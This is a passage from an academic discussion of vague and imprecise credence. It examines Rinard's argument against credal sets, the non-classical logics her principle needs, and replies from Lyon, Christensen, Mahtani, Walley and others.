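If we drop stipulation 2 instead, the speaker can sometimes stay silent, as long as nobody takes silence to mean that "yes" would be wrong. They might say "yes" for a while, fall silent, say "yes" a few more times, fall silent again and end with "no". The first silence marks a sharp change in the speaker's behaviour, but it does not divide the accurate intervals from the others. Fine makes a similar point about baldness. If you call one man bald and decline to call the next one bald, you distinguish between your responses without distinguishing between the men.

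### The price in logic

Rinard's reply explains how a speaker could get through the march without revealing a sharp line, but it does not settle whether the principle is consistent. Rinard concedes that the principle requires a logic without the law of excluded middle (the law that every claim of the form "P or not P" is true), and leaves building such a logic to a future theory of vagueness.

An obvious candidate is intuitionistic logic, which does not include that law. Let A₁ be the claim that the first interval in the march is accurate, A₂ the claim that the second is, and so on up to Aₙ. Call a claim settled if either it or its negation is true. Rinard denies that all these claims are settled:

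not [(A₁ or not A₁) and (A₂ or not A₂) and … and (Aₙ or not Aₙ)]

Fine points out that in intuitionistic logic one can consistently deny that every x is either F or not F, but cannot consistently deny a conjunction of finitely many claims of the form "A or not A". The case of a single claim shows why. Suppose "A or not A" is false. If A were true, "A or not A" would be true, so A is not true. But then "not A" is true, and so is "A or not A", which contradicts the supposition.

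Suppose that A₁ and A₂ are not both settled. If A₁ is settled, then A₂ is not, which we have just seen is impossible. So A₁ is not settled, which is impossible for the same reason. Adding one claim at a time extends the argument to any finite number of claims, including the billion or so in the forced march. It doesn't extend the argument to infinitely many claims, so denying that all the numbers from 0 to 1 are settled can be consistent.

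Insurmountable Unclassifiability is about all those numbers, so Rinard could try to limit the denial to the infinite case. But the reply to the forced march depends on denying that every interval in a finite series is settled. If every interval were settled, there would be a last accurate one, which would locate the sharp line to within a billionth. An intuitionist also can't deny that there is an accurate interval followed by an inaccurate one. On that view, since the last interval, [0, 0], is inaccurate, the one before it must be inaccurate too, and so on back to [0, 1], which is plainly accurate.

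Rinard could instead refuse to assert that every interval is settled, without asserting that some interval is not. Intuitionistic logic permits this, as do three-valued logics that use Stephen Kleene's "strong" tables, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the sorites discusses. In these three-valued logics, if some intervals are settled and it is indeterminate whether the others are, the statement that all of them are settled is indeterminate, and so is its negation.

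This would avoid the contradiction but weaken Rinard's case. The argument against credal sets assumes that no exact number divides the numbers of which MC is determinately true from the rest. Declining to say that there is such a number does not contradict a defender of credal sets who says there is. The proof that LUCKY has no most specific accurate interval also depends on denying that there is such a number. Only the charge that any particular endpoint seems arbitrary would be unaffected. Fine calls the refusal to deny a sharp line "extraordinary and quite counter-intuitive", and adds that it only moves the line to the edge of the definite cases.

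Fine's own logic allows the denial that Rinard needs. It evaluates sentences relative to different uses of the language, some of which are compatible with each other. "Not P" is true under a use if P is not true under any use compatible with it. "P or Q" is true under a use if at least one of P and Q is. Suppose there are just two uses, which are compatible, and that P is true only under the first and Q only under the second. Under the first use, Q is not true, but "not Q" isn't true either, because Q is true under a compatible use. Likewise, neither P nor "not P" is true under the second use. So neither use makes "P or not P" and "Q or not Q" true together, and the denial that both hold is true under both uses. Yet denying either one alone is still a contradiction. Rinard needs this combination, in which not every case is settled but no case is unsettled.

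One drawback is that you can no longer always infer "not Q" from "P" and "not both P and Q". Under the P-use, both premises are true and the conclusion is not true. This failure blocks the step-by-step argument backward from [0, 0] to [0, 1], but the rule seems sound, and people use it all the time. Fine can reply that the rule remains reliable whenever "Q or not Q" holds.

Ditter (2020), in *Fine on the Possibility of Vagueness*, raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose we add to Fine's logic a second negation that obeys reductio ad absurdum, the rule that you may deny an assumption if it contradicts what you already accept. Ditter proves that no claim could then be compatible with the clear verdicts at both ends of a series and still rule out every sharp division of it. He also proves that adding this negation doesn't change which of the original sentences follow from which.

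Fine could answer that the new negation has no intelligible meaning. He already says this of a "not-true" that applies whenever a sentence fails to be true, even if its ordinary negation also fails to be true. But that answer would be awkward for Rinard. Her argument that "as true as possible" has no borderline cases counts anything below the top grade as not "as true as possible", which looks much like the notion Fine rejects. If it is the same notion, Rinard cannot adopt Fine's logic and leave the principle and its defence as they are.

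Rinard also likens the principle to Horgan's "transvaluationism". According to Hull's *Bipolar disorder* (2005), Horgan holds that vague terms are in one respect incoherent but remain useful because a non-classical logic can contain the incoherence. Hull argues that the logic fails to contain it. Even if Horgan is right, Rinard could not comfortably rely on his view, because Rinard rejects precise credences and credal sets for describing belief inaccurately, and an incoherent account of belief could hardly be more accurate.

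## How can defenders of credal sets reply?

Rinard treats a credal set as a literal description of a person's belief, including the set's exact endpoints. Defenders can reply that they never meant it so literally. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, argues that credal sets are imperfect models of belief and suspects that most philosophers who use them would agree, though few have said so in print.

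### Lake Champlain and Andromeda

In a footnote to *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), which Lyon quotes, David Christensen compares a range of credences to the latitudes of Lake Champlain. We might say the lake runs from 43°32′15″ N to 45°3′24″ N. It has no exact southernmost or northernmost point, but the description is still accurate enough, and far better than picking one latitude in between. Christensen thinks a range from 0.2 to 0.3 could describe a rational person's confidence in the same way, even if it is vague which values the evidence rules out.

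The comparison works for the lake because a few metres of muddy shore make no difference when the two latitudes are about 169 kilometres apart. Maher (2006), in a *Book Review* of Christensen's work, objects that confidence is often much vaguer than that, citing the probability, given our evidence, that there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy. LUCKY seems similar. Rinard considers 0.00009, 0.0001 and 0.000121 for the upper end of your credence. These figures differ by up to 0.000031, which is more than a third of the length of a range from 0.00002 to 0.0001. The same proportion of Lake Champlain would be about 65 kilometres.

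Lyon points out that Christensen said only that a range *may* be very accurate, not that it always is. Maher doesn't call for a better kind of range, but prefers a single number as an exact stand-in for an inexact state of belief, because it is "simpler, and likely to be more fruitful". On Lyon's reading, Christensen and Maher agree that rational confidence can be vague, but disagree about which model best balances accuracy and simplicity. Rinard's objection cannot settle that dispute, because it implies that the number and the range are inaccurate for the same reason.

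How much complexity a model needs depends on what it is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on imprecise probabilities, as revised in 2019, gives this pragmatic answer when it considers whether the case for sets of functions also leads to sets of sets, and so on. You can ignore the moon when you work out the path of a cannonball, but not when you predict the tides, and you can ignore Venus in both cases. Similarly, we need sets of functions to represent suspended judgement or the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urn, but we should not add more complexity than we need. The entry concedes that the regress would be much harder to avoid for anyone who wants a complete formal account of what belief is. Rinard is asking whether such an account is possible, so the pragmatic answer limits the damage the objection does but does not refute it.

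Defenders who treat credal sets as models must also explain why one set is a better model than another, as Lyon accepts. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, *about* 30 of them black and the rest red or blue in an unknown proportion. Defenders need to say why a range from 0 to 0.7 models your credence in blue better than a range from 0 to 0.5. Lyon replies that our standards of accuracy will be vague too, but that we manage well enough with vagueness elsewhere. We can usefully give GPS coordinates for the peak of Mount Kosciuszko, although it has no exact location. Rinard's minimal interpretation gives a more definite answer. The range from 0 to 0.5 is inaccurate because you are not clearly less confident of blue than of heads on a coin with a bias of 0.6.

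Kaplan (2010), in *In defense of modest probabilism*, also defends his own version of the view, Modest Probabilism, against the charge that giving up precise credences does not avoid unwarranted precision. His reason for rejecting precise credences makes it hard for him to excuse exact endpoints as a harmless idealisation. In a 1983 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, he grants that a standard no human can meet might still be a useful ideal. He objects that precise credences are the wrong ideal, because a person who had them would not be "giving evidence its due". But your evidence about clovers no more favours 0.0001 over 0.00009 as an upper endpoint than it favours one precise credence over its neighbour. If exact numbers are the wrong ideal for that reason, exact endpoints seem to be as well.

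### Describing belief in part

Defenders can also say that a credal set describes only some of your beliefs. Peter Walley, in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), distinguished exhaustive models, which capture all and only your dispositions to bet, from non-exhaustive models, which capture some of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Walley suggested that most models are non-exhaustive.

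Suppose you would certainly pay 10p for a ticket worth £1 if your neighbour has sardines, and would certainly sell such a ticket for 90p. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 records both facts. An exhaustive range also implies that you would not pay 11p, whereas a non-exhaustive range leaves that open. In a non-exhaustive range, 0.1 marks where the description stops, not where your willingness to buy stops, so it does no harm if the figure is arbitrary.

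This reply grants most of what Rinard wants. The minimal interpretation is also non-exhaustive, and a defender who adopts a non-exhaustive reading can keep using credal sets but can no longer say that your credence in LUCKY *is* a certain range. The two sides can still disagree about whether any credal set describes your beliefs completely. If one does, it has exact endpoints, and Rinard's objection applies to it even if nobody writes it down. If none does, the defender has accepted Rinard's main conclusion and shares the problem of finding a logic for it.

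### Membership by degrees

Lyon also offers a more elaborate model, in which functions belong to a credal set to different degrees. He represents his own credence that it will rain with a beta curve whose parameters are 21 and 6. Its height at x is proportional to x²⁰(1 − x)⁵, which is greatest at 0.8. If we scale the curve so that its peak has degree 1, then 0.7 belongs to the credence to degree 0.53, 0.69 to degree 0.46, and 0.5 to degree 0.008. The curve therefore gives 0.7 and 0.69 similar degrees. An interval from 0.7 to 0.9 would include 0.7 and exclude 0.69, although nothing in the evidence separates them so sharply.

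Lyon admits that the curve is itself too precise. It is implausible that anyone has such a function in their head, and Lyon's evidence does not favour a second parameter of 6 over one of 6.1. He claims only that the curve is a better model of his credence than any single number or interval.

As a literal description, the curve would face Rinard's objection to degrees of truth. It avoids one sharp line, because it is above zero everywhere between 0 and 1, so no value between them marks the edge of the set. But on a similar curve for LUCKY, a function that gives LUCKY 0.95 would belong to your credal set to some tiny degree, and according to that function you are less confident of heads on a coin with a bias of 0.9 than of finding a clover. If MC is fully true only when it holds on every function with any degree of membership, it is not fully true even of 0.9, where it clearly applies. For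 MC to be fully true of 0.9, the curve must fall to zero somewhere below 0.9, and that point is a sharp line. The peak is also a problem, because only 0.8 belongs fully to Lyon's credence in rain, and 0.8 seems as arbitrary there as it would as a precise credence.

Lyon responds more successfully to a related objection about learning. Rinard argued in 2013 that you can learn from experience only if your credal set leaves out values too close to 0 or 1, and that any cut-off is arbitrary, even in a fuzzy set. Lyon replies that a fuzzy credence can change even if its outer limits stay the same. Suppose your fuzzy credence in rain peaks at 0.8, and you learn something three times as likely if it will rain as if it won't. If each function keeps its degree of membership when you conditionalise it, the peak moves to about 0.92, while values near 0 still belong to the set very slightly.

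This does not help someone who starts with no evidence. The natural curve for that person is flat, and a flat curve stays flat whatever they learn, while any other curve is arbitrary. Lyon appeals to Sturgeon's principle that confidence should match the evidence, and infers that a person with no evidence should have no credence for a model to represent. That is hard to reconcile with Rinard's example of Candace, who knows nothing about the marbles in MYSTERY but should still be less confident of drawing green from it than from an urn she knows is all green.

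Lyon's survey gives a practical reason to use more than one model. He paid 350 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to answer 30 questions about future events, such as the Academy Awards and whether Egypt would free certain journalists by a given date. For each event they gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Lyon then pooled the answers in three ways:

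- a plain average of the best guesses
- an average of the best guesses that gave more weight to people with narrower ranges
- an average of the midpoints of the ranges, with the same weights

The weight was 1 minus the width of the range. If Ann guesses 0.8 with a range from 0.7 to 0.9, and Bob guesses 0.4 with a range from 0.1 to 0.7, their weights are 0.8 and 0.4. The weighted average is about 0.67, compared with a plain average of 0.6.

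Lyon scored each forecast by its squared distance from the truth, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The weighted best guesses improved on the plain average by 7.6% (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 11.1%), and the weighted midpoints improved on it by 4.8% (0.8% to 8.8%). So the ranges added useful information to the best guesses, which themselves contained information that the midpoints lacked. This counts against Maher's view that single numbers are likely to be more fruitful. But nobody in the survey drew a curve, and the result makes just as much sense if people have precise credences and a rough idea of how reliable they are. The result does show that rough ranges are worth asking for, but Rinard never denied this.

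### Other formal models

Instead of degrees of membership, a defender might give each function in the set a probability of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains why this tends to lead back to a single function. In Ellsberg's urn example, if a function on which blue has probability 0 and one on which it has probability 2/3 get equal weight, the average is 1/3, the same as for red. Someone who bets according to that average is using a single function again, and the view can no longer explain why anyone would prefer a bet on red. Exact weights would also add more of the precision that Rinard complains about. Jon Williamson thinks we should stop at a single function and never step onto the "uncertainty escalator". Karge (2023), in *Second-Order Confidence in Supervaluationism*, discusses second-order confidence in response to a different objection, Wilcox's, about whether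 unspecific evidence calls for wide ranges.

Nicholas Smith has more recently argued for replacing credal sets with Dempster–Shafer belief functions, which he considers simpler, more flexible and easier to interpret. A belief function gives each proposition one number for how strongly the evidence supports it, and the numbers for a proposition and its negation can add up to less than 1. For Ellsberg's urn, red gets 1/3 and "blue or yellow" gets 2/3, but blue and yellow get 0 each, since nothing supports either one specifically. Belief functions represent unspecific evidence well, but they don't help with LUCKY, because your evidence about clovers doesn't support LUCKY to an exact degree, just as it doesn't fix an exact end for a range.

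### Vagueness in the word "credence"

In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani defends precise credences by placing the vagueness in our language. Your resting heart rate is the rate at which your heart would beat if you were at rest. But you could rest by lying down in a cool room or sitting up in a warm one, and your heart would beat at different rates. We should not conclude that you have no resting heart rate, since doctors make good use of the figure, and yours is certainly between 20 and 200 beats a minute. Mahtani's solution is that "resting heart rate" has many admissible precise meanings, each of which gives you exactly one rate.

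"Credence" works in the same way on this view. One admissible meaning might make your credence in the sardines 0.352 and another might make it 0.353. You have a precise credence on every admissible meaning, so it is determinately true that you have one, but no number is determinately your credence. The view also makes it easy to compare people's confidence. If my credal set gives the sardines values from 0.2 to 0.6 and yours gives them values from 0.3 to 0.7, a defender of credal sets needs a further rule to say whether you are more confident than I am. For Mahtani, each admissible meaning of "credence" gives both of us a precise credence, which settles whether you are more confident on that meaning.

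Ellsberg's urn is harder for this view. No single probability function fits the usual pair of preferences, so on every admissible meaning, someone who maximises expected value does not have both. Mahtani suggests that supervaluationists could adopt a rule that mentions the admissible meanings themselves, such as choosing the option whose lowest expected value on any of them is highest. That rule allows both preferences, but it makes your choices depend on where the boundary of the admissible meanings lies.

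Mahtani argues that supervaluationists need not stop at an exact point, because the word "admissible" is itself vague, as is the language used to describe that vagueness, and so on without end. Defenders of credal sets could try the same reply, saying that it is vague which functions belong to your set and treating that vagueness as supervaluationists do. Mahtani objects that they would then need two theories, one to replace precise credences with sets and another to handle the sets' vague edges, when the second could have done the whole job by itself.

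The objection is good against people who adopt credal sets only because no exact number seems to be their credence, but weaker against those who adopt them because their evidence is unspecific. Your credence in blue runs from 0 to 2/3 because you don't know how many marbles are blue, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "credence". If the urn held *roughly* sixty blue and yellow marbles, the evidence would be vague as well as unspecific, and it would not be excessive to have one theory for the vagueness and another for the unspecificity.

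Defenders could instead replace the set with a set of sets, then a set of sets of sets, and so on. Mahtani replies that defenders gave up the single function because the set was a better model, so they should also give up each model in the series for the next, and will never reach one they can keep. A supervaluationist avoids this problem, because a theory can be correct even if we state it in vague words. Sets of sets would not remove the sharp line either. If the sets have upper ends for LUCKY of 0.00009, 0.0001 and 0.000121, every function in every set agrees that MC is true of the numbers above 0.000121, but the functions do not all agree about any lower number.

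Rinard's argument about the "absolutely tall" applies to Mahtani's series of languages only if we can express "not borderline at any level". It is doubtful that we can if each language describes only the languages below it. But the claim that every language in the series is vague is already about every level. If we can understand that claim, it is hard to see why we could not understand "determinately true in every language in the series", which is all that Rinard needs.

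But a supervaluationist could accept Rinard's phrase "absolutely tall". Supervaluationists already accept that there is a last number of hairs at which a person is bald, and add that no number is determinately the last. They can say the same about the last height that is absolutely tall. Mahtani likewise accepts that your credence in LUCKY is some exact number, which Rinard thinks is simply false. Their main disagreement therefore arises before any hierarchy of higher-order vagueness, and is about whether we can accept a sharp line if nothing determines where it is. Anyone who accepts one loses one of the main reasons for giving up precise credences, and Mahtani concludes that we should abandon credal sets as unnecessary.

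### Is fuzzy confidence an answer?

Sturgeon's fuzzy confidence is meant to lack exact ends from the start. In a footnote to *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga mentions the idea as a possible amendment to interval-valued credences, but he sets it aside because his argument against them does not depend on it. The idea is more than an amendment, because an interval is defined by its ends. Sturgeon explains that confidence lacks exact ends when the evidence for it lacks them, and Rinard agrees that a perfectly rational person's confidence could lack them. But Sturgeon rejects credal sets and, at least in 2008, had no other formal model that he thought worked well. Calling your confidence in LUCKY fuzzy therefore mostly restates what a model would have to represent.

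It also leaves open what fuzziness is. If it means that some values are borderline, between those clearly inside your confidence and those clearly outside it, we can ask where the clear ones stop, and Rinard's objection arises again. If it means that the values do not divide in that way, then Sturgeon needs something like Insurmountable Unclassifiability.
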